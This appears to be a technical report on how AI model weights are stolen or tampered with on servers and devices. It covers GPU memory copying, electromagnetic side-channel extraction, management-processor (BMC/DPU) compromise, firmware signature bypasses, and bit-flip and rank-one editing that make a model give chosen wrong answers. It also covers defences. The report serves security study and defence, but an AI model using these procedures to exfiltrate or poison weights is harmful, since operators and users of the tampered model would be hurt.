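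Both attacks yield raw bytes, and only the serving software keeps a record of which bytes belong to which layer. In practice, an attacker can largely work this out from how the bytes are arranged. PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and vLLM make loading and reading fast by storing weights in large continuous blocks, in the order in which the model uses them. With the default settings, more than 91% of the address ranges for an 8-billion-weight Llama model occupied neighbouring pages of physical memory, as did almost 96% of those for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model.

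A language model also repeats the same kind of layer dozens of times. In an example from Jain and colleagues, each layer started at the same distance from the one before. An attacker who sees that spacing can tell where the layers begin and how large they are. If the architecture is public, the attacker also knows the dimensions of every matrix and can divide up the bytes to match.

In a test by Jain and colleagues, the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one question with its correct answer. The attacker copied the GPU's memory by the TunnelS method, grouped neighbouring pages into blocks, and tried the blocks in different orders until the reassembled model gave the right answer. This recovered up to 11 GB of weights, or 16 layers of a Llama model, in about eight hours. Copying that much data would take only about ten seconds at the rate they report, so nearly all the time went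 into finding the right order.

### Scrambling the layout

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues released in June 2026, is a software defence designed to make copying a model impractical. It loads the layers in random order, scatters each layer's 2 MB pages across HBM, and can reshuffle the pages while the service is running. It also fills idle time on the PCIe link with harmless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it. The GPU's address tables still point the program to the right data, so the model's answers don't change.

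After scrambling, less than 3% of the address ranges occupied neighbouring pages. In a repeat of the eight-hour test, the attacker could not reassemble even a 64 MB model. A model of that size fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

The evidence that CloakLM protects against Hermes is weaker. Jain and colleagues had no PCIe recorder, so they logged the transfers in software and converted the log into simulated packets. They could perfectly reconstruct a convolutional network (a type often used for images) that sorted inputs into two classes from these packets. When CloakLM randomised the loading order, the copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing. They did not repeat this test on a language model.

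Jain and colleagues found that the defence did not measurably slow the model's answers if it reshuffled the pages no more than once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The filler traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, but it also delayed the start of the service by 9 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. At that rate, a 70-billion-weight model would take about 80 seconds longer to start. This delay matters little for a service that runs for weeks, but more for an operator who starts and stops servers to follow demand.

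CloakLM rearranges the weights but does not encrypt them, so an attacker may not need to try every order. Suppose the victim's model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, meaning a public model trained further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so the attacker could look for the closest match to each stolen page in the public model, which would take far fewer than 10³⁵ attempts. Jain and colleagues did not test this approach. They say their aim is to make theft harder, and accept that determined attackers may eventually get around the defence.

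They also exclude the most powerful attackers. CloakLM trusts the operating system, hypervisor, drivers and firmware of the server that runs the model. Anyone who controls one of these may be able to read the table that records where each page went and put the pages back in order. CloakLM can therefore hinder a neighbouring machine, another customer's GPU or a device on the bus, but it would do little against the server's administrator, which in the hospital example is the data-centre firm.

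### Measuring a chip's emissions

A chip also leaks information without any electrical connection to it. Its transistors draw current when they switch, and the changing current produces a weak electromagnetic field that depends partly on the data. Since the 1990s, researchers have used such unintended physical signals, called side channels, to extract cryptographic keys from smart cards. Neural networks are a much larger target. A key is short and has a fixed length, whereas a network may have millions or billions of weights that leak to different degrees in different layers (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, 2026).

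An attacker usually needs to know a model's architecture before looking for its weights. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered a model's architecture from Google's Edge TPU, an AI chip for small devices. They removed the cooling fan and heat sink, found the spot on the chip with the strongest signal, and recorded the emissions while the model ran. They then identified the layers one at a time, in order. For each layer, they ran up to 5,530 possible configurations on the same device and looked for the one whose emissions matched best.

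Kurian and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them for image recognition or object detection, and identified the layer settings with an average accuracy of 99.91%. The mistakes were small. In MobileNet V2, a 63-layer model, for example, they mistook a layer with 965 neurons for one with 963. Each layer took about three hours, so a 63-layer model would take about eight days. Their equipment included a motorised probe station, an oscilloscope and a device that recognised patterns in the signal to start each recording at the right moment.

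The attack in *TPUXtract* did not recover any weights. Someone who has only the architecture must still train the model, which is usually the expensive part. But the scan-chain attacks and the main attacks on GPU weights all assume that the attacker knows the architecture, and *TPUXtract* shows that keeping it secret may not stop these attacks. If the model is openly published, the attacker does not need to extract the architecture.

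Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025), in *BarraCUDA*, extracted weights from two NVIDIA Jetson boards. Their attack relies on the fact that a GPU cannot add up all of a neuron's inputs at once. It builds the sum in steps:

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is an input that the attacker knows and *w*ⱼ is a secret weight. When a register changes from the old sum to the new one, some of its bits switch between 0 and 1, and the strength of the emission depends on how many do. The attacker proceeds as follows:

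1. Run the network on many known inputs and record the emissions each time.
2. Guess a value for the weight, and calculate how many bits would switch for each input.
3. Compare these predictions with the recordings, and keep the guess that correlates with them most strongly.
4. Use the recovered weight to calculate the new sum, then move on to the next weight.

Most trained weights lie between −5 and 5. A 16-bit weight in that range has only about 35,000 possible values, so the attacker can try them all. But the GPU performs many other calculations at the same time, and averaging out their noise takes a very large number of recordings.

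Horvath and colleagues removed the heat sinks, cooled the boards with an external fan and placed a small probe beside capacitors near the chip. Their oscilloscope took 10 billion samples per second. To learn when each weight's signal appeared, they also used a board of the same type loaded with weights they had chosen. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, which acknowledged them and advised users to prevent physical access.

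A year later, a related team (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked Tensor Cores in *Kraken*. These faster circuits perform most of the matrix arithmetic when current GPUs run language models, and they multiply one weight by several inputs at once. *BarraCUDA* had modelled a single calculation and treated the others as noise. *Kraken* adds the predicted emissions of all 16 calculations that share a weight, which matches the recordings better. In one case, combining recordings from three moments when the GPU used the same weight reduced the number needed to about 10,000.

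| Target | Recordings needed | Time | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano, 16-bit weights | Up to 20 million | 11 to 12 days to record and align, then 6 minutes per weight | 9,564 parameters of a network with millions |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights | Up to 3 million | 2 days to record and align, then 5 minutes per weight | 316 parameters of a network with millions |
| Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | Typically 100,000 to 300,000 | Not reported | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network |
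| RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, from 1 metre | 2 million | Not reported | Rankings of possible values for single weights |

The two attacks in *BarraCUDA* recovered well under 1% of the EfficientNet-B0 network. At six minutes per weight, recovering a million weights would take one computer more than 11 years. The work is easy to split, so a thousand computers could finish in about four days, and the same recordings can be used for many weights. Horvath and colleagues therefore judged that copying the full network was beyond their own resources but within those of a well-funded company or state. At the same rate, however, a model with 70 billion weights would take one computer about 800,000 years, or a thousand computers about 800 years.

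Besides the number of weights, an attacker has to deal with how the chip multiplies them. On the Orin Nano, one instruction multiplies four 8-bit weights by four inputs and adds the results, so the attacker would have to guess all four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations. *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* describe avoiding this by setting three of the inputs to zero. This method does not work on a language model, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers and users can't choose those numbers individually.

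The test on a language model was much more limited. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues used an antenna and a software-defined radio to record emissions from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They recorded from 25 centimetres away, and from 1 metre away through glass. They assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation, then ranked the 5,106 plausible values for the eighth. At 1 metre, the correct value came first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. Without the seven known weights, the attacker might face up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) possibilities for each weight.

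This experiment shows that a GPU's emissions carry some information about a language model's weights even at a distance. It did not copy the model, and *Kraken* describes the long-range attack as not yet practical. The same recordings clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated, so an observer could learn something about how people were using it without recovering any weights.

Metal shielding would block the long-range signal, but is less useful against someone who can open the case. Designers can also make the chip perform its multiplications in a random order, or mix the data with random numbers so that the emissions no longer match the attacker's predictions. Both slow the model down. For 16-bit networks, *BarraCUDA* suggests starting each sum from the secret bias instead of zero, which has less overhead. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together,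 which raises the number of possibilities from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion.

### Why a small add-on is easier to copy

Many companies don't train a language model from scratch. They take a public one and adapt it, often by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapted matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

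where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *r* is small. The original matrix has *d*² weights and the add-on has 2*dr*. If *d* is 8,192 and *r* is 16, that is about 67 million against 262,000, so the add-on is 256 times smaller.

An attacker can download the public model legally and needs to steal only the add-on, which contains what the company's own data and training contributed. If the same proportion held throughout a 70-billion-weight model, the add-on would be about 550 MB. Copying it through a 10 Mbit/s debug port would take a little over seven minutes, compared with 31 hours for the full model, so the technician with ten minutes would have time to finish.

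*Kraken* makes the same argument for electromagnetic attacks but does not extract an add-on. The add-on in this example would still have about 270 million weights, far more than any of these attacks has recovered. A more realistic target would be a small model on an edge device, with an add-on for only a few of its matrices. The company can also merge the add-on into the original weights before deployment. The attacker would then have to measure the merged matrices, which are much larger than the add-on's, although knowing the public model would still narrow the possible values.

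### Encrypting the weights on a small device

A small device is the easiest target for direct copying, through its debug port or from its flash memory. Some manufacturers therefore let developers encrypt the weights in flash and decrypt them only inside the AI accelerator.

STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU*, a guide for developers, explains how the company's STM32N6 microcontrollers use a model whose weights are encrypted in memory. Before the model runs, a trusted program loads a 128-bit key into the accelerator. The accelerator then fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them as they arrive, which adds only three or four clock cycles of delay. According to STMicroelectronics, the decrypted data never leaves the accelerator's internal circuits in readable form and can't easily be reached with a debugger. The encryption also depends on the memory address, so the device can't decrypt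 a block that someone has moved.

Someone who copies the flash chip therefore gets weights that are useless without the key. The protection has several gaps, however:

- The accelerator does not encrypt the intermediate values that pass between layers, or the instructions that describe the model's structure.
- Some models include steps that the accelerator cannot perform. The main processor carries them out, and the accelerator first decrypts the weights for those steps into ordinary working memory, where they stay while the processor uses them.
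- STMicroelectronics leaves the creation, delivery and storage of the keys to the developer. A key shared by a whole product line carries the same risk as a shared debug password.
- Encryption and decryption are the same operation, so applying it twice with the same settings returns the original data. An intruder who can control the accelerator while the key is loaded may be able to have it decrypt the weights without ever learning the key.

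The exposed intermediate values matter because, in the scan-chain attacks, Jiang and colleagues needed only the architecture and the inputs and outputs of each layer to solve for the weights. An attacker who could read a device's working memory might collect similar data without decrypting anything. Nobody has demonstrated this on the STMicroelectronics chip in the work described here, and it would be harder if the chip rounded the values between layers to 8 bits, because the equations would no longer be exact. To prevent it, a developer has to restrict access to the working memory as well as encrypt the flash.

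Encrypting the weights in flash does not remove electromagnetic emissions either, because the accelerator must still calculate with the decrypted weights. Horvath and colleagues measured emissions from this kind of arithmetic on the Jetson boards. Their method would need adapting to a different chip, but an attacker would have far less to recover from a model with thousands of weights instead of billions.

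## Management processors in AI servers as a route to the model

Management processors are designed to let administrators control servers remotely, so they can also give an attacker access to a model over a network. Measuring a chip's emissions, by contrast, requires someone near the chip.

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory and firmware, and usually its own network connection. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, administrators can use it to change the host's startup settings and control how it starts. NVIDIA's DGX H100, an AI server, relies on a BMC.

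A data processing unit (DPU) takes over networking, encryption and security work from the host's main processor. NVIDIA puts its BlueField-4 card into every compute and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform. WWT, a technology reseller, lists four GPUs and one BlueField-4 in each compute tray of the NVL72 version. The compute trays in a 72-GPU rack therefore hold 18 of these cards, each connected directly to a host that runs AI models.

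### What the host's security software can't inspect

A BMC is separate from the host, so an intruder can put malicious software on it without adding a file or program that the host's security tools would find. Reinstalling the host's operating system won't remove the malicious software. NVIDIA warns that such an intrusion can be difficult or impossible to detect.

NVIDIA presents the same separation as an advantage of its BlueField DPUs. An intruder who takes over the host's operating system may be able to switch off its security software, but the DPU continues to monitor the host and enforce network rules. This protection fails if an intruder controls the DPU, and the separation then keeps the host's defenders out of it.

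A DPU may read the host's memory for a legitimate purpose. According to WWT, NVIDIA's monitoring tool DOCA Argus gathers information about network traffic by analysing selected parts of the memory of the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. An operator who wants this monitoring can't completely block the DPU's access to host memory.

### From the management processor to the host's memory

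A BMC usually gives an attacker access to the host's memory indirectly, through control over how the host starts. NVIDIA's security researchers tried this with BMC firmware common in data-centre servers. Once they controlled the BMC, they used its remote keyboard and screen to change the host's startup options and obtained a command line on the host without a password.

Secure Boot, which makes a computer check the signatures on its startup software, was off in that test. The researchers note that an attacker could have used the BMC to switch it off anyway, unless a password protected the host's firmware settings. They also confirmed that they could disable Secure Boot by using the BMC to write directly to the flash chip that stores those settings.

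An intruder who gets this far has an administrator's usual access to the model. But changes to the startup options take effect only after a restart, which interrupts the service and clears the model from memory. The operator may notice, and an intruder who wants the running model has to wait for it to load again. The host's disk in NVIDIA's test was also unencrypted, so an intruder on a similar server could change a model file before the host loads it.

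Access through a DPU is harder to detect, because the DPU can use direct memory access (DMA) while the host keeps running. The host's main processor takes no part in the transfer, so the host's logs may contain no sign of it. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, by Lyakhov and Michael, demonstrates a DMA attack launched from an NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU against a host.

The attacker still has to find the weights among the raw bytes, but the regular layout that Jain and colleagues found in GPU memory suggests this is often possible. How much of the memory the DPU can reach depends on the IOMMU, the hardware that limits each device's DMA.

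### Eclypsium's demonstration of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of this kind of attack on an AI model. The test ran on an NVIDIA platform, but Eclypsium says the same approach could work on other makers' hardware.

Eclypsium used the DPU's access to the machine's memory to change the model's weights remotely. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the attacker generally has to be on a network that connects to a DPU or a BMC, and the operator must have left certain security settings disabled.

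In one test, the altered model assigned a far higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a user asked about chest pain, and the model told them to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign that anything had changed.

That minute presumably doesn't include getting into the network or deciding which weights to change, which requires separate calculations. It suggests that an attacker can edit a model much faster than copy a large one. Copying a 140 GB model would take more than two minutes at the rate Jain and colleagues measured, but writing a few thousand changed weights would take a tiny fraction of a second.

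The demonstration shows that an attacker can use a DPU to change chosen answers. The precision of the changes is harder to judge because CNN's account omits the model's name, the number of changed weights and whether the model's other answers got worse. Precision matters because users would soon complain about a model that gave bad answers to everything.

A change less obvious than the two in the demonstration could be more useful to an attacker. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's report, which suggests biasing a coding model towards "selecting an unsafe dependency", meaning an outside software component with security problems. A doctor would recognise the chest-pain answer as dangerous, but a programmer who found an unsafe component in AI-written code might take it for an ordinary mistake.

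An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security researcher who reviewed the findings for CNN, partly agreed, calling the attacks fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks, but saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, the other outside reviewer, described a general attack path on modern infrastructure.

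These views are compatible with Eclypsium's. The technique is old, but using it to change particular answers from an AI model is new. Eclypsium accepts that protections exist, but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. The two sides disagree about how many operators have done this properly, and the demonstration includes no figures on that.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells a platform that checks the hardware and firmware of AI servers. Its marketing says that AI data centres are growing faster than their security has matured. This is a reason for caution about its view of how urgent the problem is, but less of a reason to doubt the demonstration, since both outside reviewers found it credible and NVIDIA took part in the work (Garland, 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*). Eclypsium says that states such as China,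 Russia and the US could carry out a targeted attack this way, but CNN's report describes no real case.

CNN also mentions a security platform that NVIDIA announced in September 2026. This is probably the Open Agent Safety Platform, the subject of ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*. Its software limits the files, networks and credentials that an AI agent can use, and a hardware-based monitor called Sentry stops agents that exceed those limits. These controls could prevent an agent from gaining access to a management processor, but they would not necessarily stop a human who already controls one.

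### How attackers can get the starting access

Eclypsium's scenario begins with access to a BMC or DPU, so the risk depends heavily on how hard that access is to get. One flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let attackers bypass the login on BMCs running certain versions of MegaRAC, firmware from American Megatrends (AMI) that many server makers use. In June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that real attackers have used. The listing doesn't show that anyone used this flaw to alter an AI model.

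Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* describes similar, earlier flaws in the BMCs of NVIDIA's DGX AI servers. These flaws could let a remote attacker add a lasting backdoor. According to Eclypsium, the backdoor could control all the software on the server, including language models and their training data.

NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware that also came from AMI, and wrote working exploits for nine of them. They worked from a copy of the firmware, without the source code. One weakness was in how the BMC checked usernames. It compared the submitted name with the real one a character at a time and stopped at the first difference, so the time it took to reply revealed how many characters were right.

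An attacker who can confirm each letter separately needs at most 26*n* guesses to find a username of *n* lower-case letters, rather than the up to 26ⁿ needed when guessing the whole name at once. For an eight-letter name, that is at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion, although network delays may force the attacker to repeat each measurement several times.

The researchers then used a weakness, first reported in 2013, that causes a BMC to send a hash of the password to anyone who supplies a valid username. A hash is a scrambled form of the password that can't be reversed directly, but an attacker can hash likely passwords on their own computer and look for a match. A long random password still helps, but a limit on login attempts, such as the BlueField's ten-minute lockout, has no effect because the guesses aren't sent to the BMC.

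Another flaw could be exploited without a username or password. The login code copied input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length, so the researchers could overwrite the memory beyond it and run their own instructions. The attack was easier because the firmware lacked several protections that are standard in modern software, such as placing programs at unpredictable addresses. AMI has since fixed the flaws, but NVIDIA notes that companies across the industry use this firmware, and each affected operator still has to install the fixes.

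In the summer of 2026 the security researcher HD Moore disclosed several more BMC vulnerabilities that, according to CNN, offer a way into the kind of systems that Eclypsium attacked. BMC firmware contains so much code that further discoveries are likely. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) counted about 8.9 million lines of C in BMC firmware converted back from machine code, compared with 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel.

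### Keeping control after a restart

An attacker who breaks into a BMC's running software may lose access when the BMC restarts. To keep access, they need to replace the firmware, which signature checks are meant to prevent. Binarly, the US firmware security company where Matrosov and Pagani work, spent a year finding ways around these checks on Supermicro server boards.

A Supermicro firmware file contains several parts, and some boards use a table that lists where each part is and whether the signature covers it. The original flaw let an attacker supply their own table, so the signature check could pass on genuine signed data even though the BMC would then run something else.

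Supermicro released a fix in January 2025 that restricted where the table could place each part. By May, Binarly had found an arrangement that satisfied the new rules, along with a similar flaw in Supermicro's other method of checking firmware. Supermicro fixed both in September, but the new code dropped some of the earlier restrictions, and Binarly bypassed the fixes in October. Ivanov (2026), also of Binarly, describes these last two bypasses, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, which Supermicro fixed in January 2026.

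According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, a malicious update that bypasses validation would give an attacker complete control of the BMC, access to the host's operating system and a foothold that survives restarts. In another advisory with the same title, Binarly (2026) reports testing a bypass on a real device, which then started with a modified Linux kernel. The bypass defeated the BMC's root of trust, the component on which all later checks depend.

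However, neither flaw gives an outsider initial access. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-12006* (2026) rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10 and lists high privileges as a requirement, so an attacker would have to steal a login or use another flaw first, or trick an administrator into installing the update. Neither OpenCVE's record nor GCVE's *CVE-2025-12007* (2026) listed any known attacks in January 2026. Each record names a single Supermicro board, so these flaws are better evidence of how signature checks fail than of how many AI servers were exposed.

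A lasting change to firmware is particularly dangerous where companies rent out whole servers. Between customers, the operator normally erases the disks and reinstalls the software, but this may leave the BMC's firmware unchanged. In a press release, Binarly warns that malicious firmware could survive this process and give an attacker access to another customer's data and models. Binarly, like Eclypsium, sells products that look for such problems.

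Lyakhov and Michael showed that an attacker can also make lasting changes to a DPU. NVIDIA describes secure boot on BlueField cards as a chain of signature checks. Fuses in the chip store a hash of NVIDIA's public key, permanent code checks the key against that hash, and each piece of startup software then checks the next before running it. According to NVIDIA's documentation, runtime changes should not be able to interrupt or bypass the root of trust.

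In 2026 Lyakhov and Michael presented a bypass of UEFI Secure Boot on the BlueField-3. (UEFI is the firmware standard that most modern servers use to start an operating system.) They used it to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit (malicious software that loads before the operating system), then attacked the host from the DPU through DMA. Lyakhov works for Eclypsium, so this research and the October demonstration are not fully independent evidence. Together, the two cover most of what a patient attacker would need: ways to remain on the card, reach the host's memory from there, and change the model.

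### Separating the management network

Operators can keep outsiders from reaching a server's management processor (BMC). NVIDIA advises them to put BMCs on an isolated network, never connect them to the internet, and log changes to their firmware, settings and logins. A login bypass like CVE-2024-54085 is much less useful to an attacker who can't connect to the BMC.

The separation gives little protection against people who work on the management network, such as the data-centre technicians in the hospital example, or against an intruder who has taken over one of their computers. A server may also have an internal connection between the host and its BMC, and by default a BlueField card trusts its host. A customer who rents the whole server may therefore be able to attack these processors from the host. If BMCs can communicate with each other, an attacker who takes over one can try to attack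 the others, so operators should block that traffic too.

NVIDIA's newest servers go further in keeping customers away from management functions. A design called Astra lets customers send data over the fast network between AI servers, but only the DPU can manage that network. The DPU also manages the server's connection to the rest of the data centre. This protects against a hostile customer but gives more power to anyone who compromises the DPU.

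### Signing the firmware

Signature checks on firmware are meant to stop an intruder from making their control permanent. They work best when a separate component performs them before anything else can run. According to ACM Queue, Google's Titan security chip holds the whole machine in reset while it tests its own memory, checks its own firmware and then checks the host's startup firmware. Titan lets the main processor start only after these steps.

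Matrosov and Pagani point to weaknesses in the Supermicro boards that remained after the last fix. Supermicro did not replace the signing keys, so the signatures on older, vulnerable firmware remain valid. Other changes currently prevent anyone from installing those versions, but this could become possible again. On one board, Supermicro had also moved part of the check from a protected area into ordinary BMC software, where an attacker with full control of the BMC could bypass it.

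Old signatures are already a security problem on ordinary computers. Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company ESET found 11 old signed shims that an attacker could use to bypass Secure Boot. Shims are small programs that Microsoft signs so that computers with Secure Boot can start Linux. An attacker can supply the old shim, so a computer may be vulnerable even if the shim was never installed there.

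Microsoft revoked the 11 shims in June 2026. The certificate used to sign them expired later that month, but Secure Boot continues to accept their signatures until the computer receives an explicit instruction to reject them. Operators therefore have to install lists of revoked software as well as new firmware.

Signed firmware also doesn't prevent an attack on software that is already running. When NVIDIA's researchers overwrote the BMC's memory during login, the firmware in its flash chip could have stayed unchanged and correctly signed. A restart would remove such an intruder, but changing a model might take only a minute.

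### Enforcing limits on direct memory access

The IOMMU can block the path from a compromised DPU to the host's memory, and is probably the main protection NVIDIA had in mind in its reply to CNN. For each device, the operating system or hypervisor sets up a table of the memory pages (typically 4 KB each) that the device may read or write. The IOMMU checks every DMA request that passes through it against the table and refuses any the table doesn't allow.

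Suppose a server has 2 TB of main memory and its DPU needs 4 GB of it for network traffic. With a correctly configured IOMMU, someone who controls the DPU can reach only 0.2% of the memory instead of all of it. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* describes a small, experimental hypervisor that applies such limits by default on AMD machines with suitable hardware. The hypervisor can also record refused requests, which gives the operator a chance to notice an attack.

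The protection has several gaps:

- The IOMMU may not be active yet when the machine starts. OffSeq's *Technical Deep Dive* describes firmware from makers including ASUS and MSI that leaves memory open to DMA early in the startup process. The article is mainly concerned with attackers who have physical access or a malicious device, but a DPU with a bootkit would be a device of that kind.
- The host sets the limits, so someone who controls the host can remove them. An attacker who can change the host's firmware settings through its BMC, as NVIDIA's researchers did, may be able to switch the IOMMU off before the next start.
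- GPUs, whose memory holds the running model's weights, can sometimes exchange data with network cards directly through a switch, without passing through the IOMMU. Operators of AI servers often want these direct transfers because they are faster, so they need to restrict them separately.

An operator who also uses the DPU to monitor the host has to let the DPU read part of the host's kernel memory. The operator can still deny it write access and block it from reading the memory of the program that serves the model.

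### Measuring what started

Measured boot makes changes to firmware detectable. Secure boot stops when a signature is wrong, whereas measured boot records what the machine loaded, whether or not it was genuine. Before each component runs, the machine calculates its hash, *h*ₙ, and combines it with the record so far:

*M*ₙ = *H*(*M*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *h*ₙ)

*H* is a hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. A change to any component alters the final value. Malicious software that loads later can add to the record, but it can't feasibly find an addition that restores the expected value.

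The record is useful only if another system checks it and acts on the result. *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends making this check before a server receives any passwords or keys. BlueField cards can report measurements of their firmware and software, signed with a key that the hardware protects. If the measurements differ from the expected ones, the operator withholds the credentials, so a server with altered firmware can't use them to obtain a model or join the rest of the system. In Google's servers for its own AI chips, Titan measures the platform's firmware and configuration, according to dotmagazine (2026).

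The operator has to check every processor that can reach the model. Correct measurements from the host don't show whether the DPU has a bootkit, and measurements from the DPU don't cover the BMC. Startup measurements also wouldn't reveal a change like Eclypsium's, which altered a model's weights in memory. To find it, the operator would have to compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy. Restarting the server and reloading the model from an intact file would remove the altered weights, but an attacker who still controlled the DPU could repeat the change.

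## Changing a model's behaviour by changing its memory

Someone who can change a model's memory can ruin the model without knowing much about it, since a single wrong bit may be enough. To make it give one chosen wrong answer and otherwise behave as before, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, an attacker has to calculate the changes beforehand and usually change many more bits. Such a targeted change is also much harder to notice.

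### How one bit can ruin a network

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, five bits give an exponent *e*, and ten bits give a fraction *m*. For ordinary values, the weight is

± 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + *m*/1024)

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent is 14 (01110 in binary) and its fraction is zero. If the first exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flips elsewhere in the same number do far less:

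| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.5005 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes most weights in a typical model. Flipping that bit multiplies an ordinary weight below 1 by 65,536 and turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity.

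A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs of about 1 and weights of around 0.03, some positive and some negative, so the sum is usually near 1. If one weight becomes 32,768, the sum is about 32,768 whatever the other 999 inputs are. Neurons in the next layer that receive this value multiply it by their own weights, so within a layer or two it can outweigh everything the network has calculated from the input. An input slightly above 2 would push the product past 65,504, the largest number the FP16 format can hold.

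In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused this kind of damage on a real GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They flipped one bit in each of five image-recognition networks. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight cut the networks' average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Accuracy barely changed, to 71.24%, when the flipped bit was in the weight's fraction.

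The 0.08% is the worst result from 50 attempts on each network, each exposing a different weight to the flip. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of a network's accuracy, and all 50 took about half an hour.

The number format affects how vulnerable a model is. Many language models use bfloat16, another 16-bit format, with eight exponent bits. In bfloat16, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer weight has no exponent, so one flip can change it by at most about half its range, and an attacker needs to choose several bits carefully. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack on a ResNet-18 network with 8-bit integer weights, in which 13 flips among 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. It also reports that fewer than ten flips can disable Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with over a billion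 weights.

An attacker could use this damage for sabotage or extortion, but users would notice it almost at once, and reloading the model from an intact file would repair it.

### Making one chosen answer wrong

A targeted edit has to change the model's output for certain inputs and leave it alone for the rest. One way to calculate such an edit is rank-one model editing, which researchers developed to correct facts in language models. It treats a matrix in one of the model's layers as a lookup table. The input to the matrix represents a subject, such as a city, and the output contains what the model associates with that subject, such as the country. The editor replaces the matrix *W* with

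*W*′ = *W* + (*v** − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *W* is the original weight matrix and *W*′ is the edited one.
- *k*, the key, is the vector that enters the matrix when the model processes the chosen subject. (It has nothing to do with encryption.)
- *v** is the output vector that would make the model give the desired answer. An attacker can find it by running a private copy of the model and adjusting this vector until the answer appears.
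- *v** − *Wk* is the difference between the desired output and the current one.
- *C* summarises the inputs that the matrix normally receives. It is the average of *xx*ᵀ over many input vectors *x* from ordinary text, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a whole matrix, while *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k* is a single number.

If the input is *k*, the last two factors cancel and the output is exactly *v**. For any other input *x*, the output changes by

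(*v** − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*x*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The fraction measures how much *x* has in common with *k*. If it is zero, the edit does not affect *x*. The matrix *C* makes the edit depend less on features common in ordinary text and more on those that distinguish the chosen subject. Of all the changes to *W* that produce *v** for *k*, this one has the smallest average squared effect on ordinary inputs.

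For example, suppose *W* and *C* are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the layer initially returns its input unchanged. The attacker wants the input *k* = (1, 0) to give *v** = (0, 1). The difference *v** − *Wk* is (−1, 1), *C*⁻¹*k* is (1, 0), and the divisor is 1. The formula therefore adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0) to *W*, so *W*′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The input (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as the attacker intended, and the input (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But (0.2, 1), which overlaps slightly with *k*, used to give (0.2, 1) and now gives (0, 1.2). In a real model, nearly all inputs overlap at least slightly with the key, so an edit usually has small side effects.

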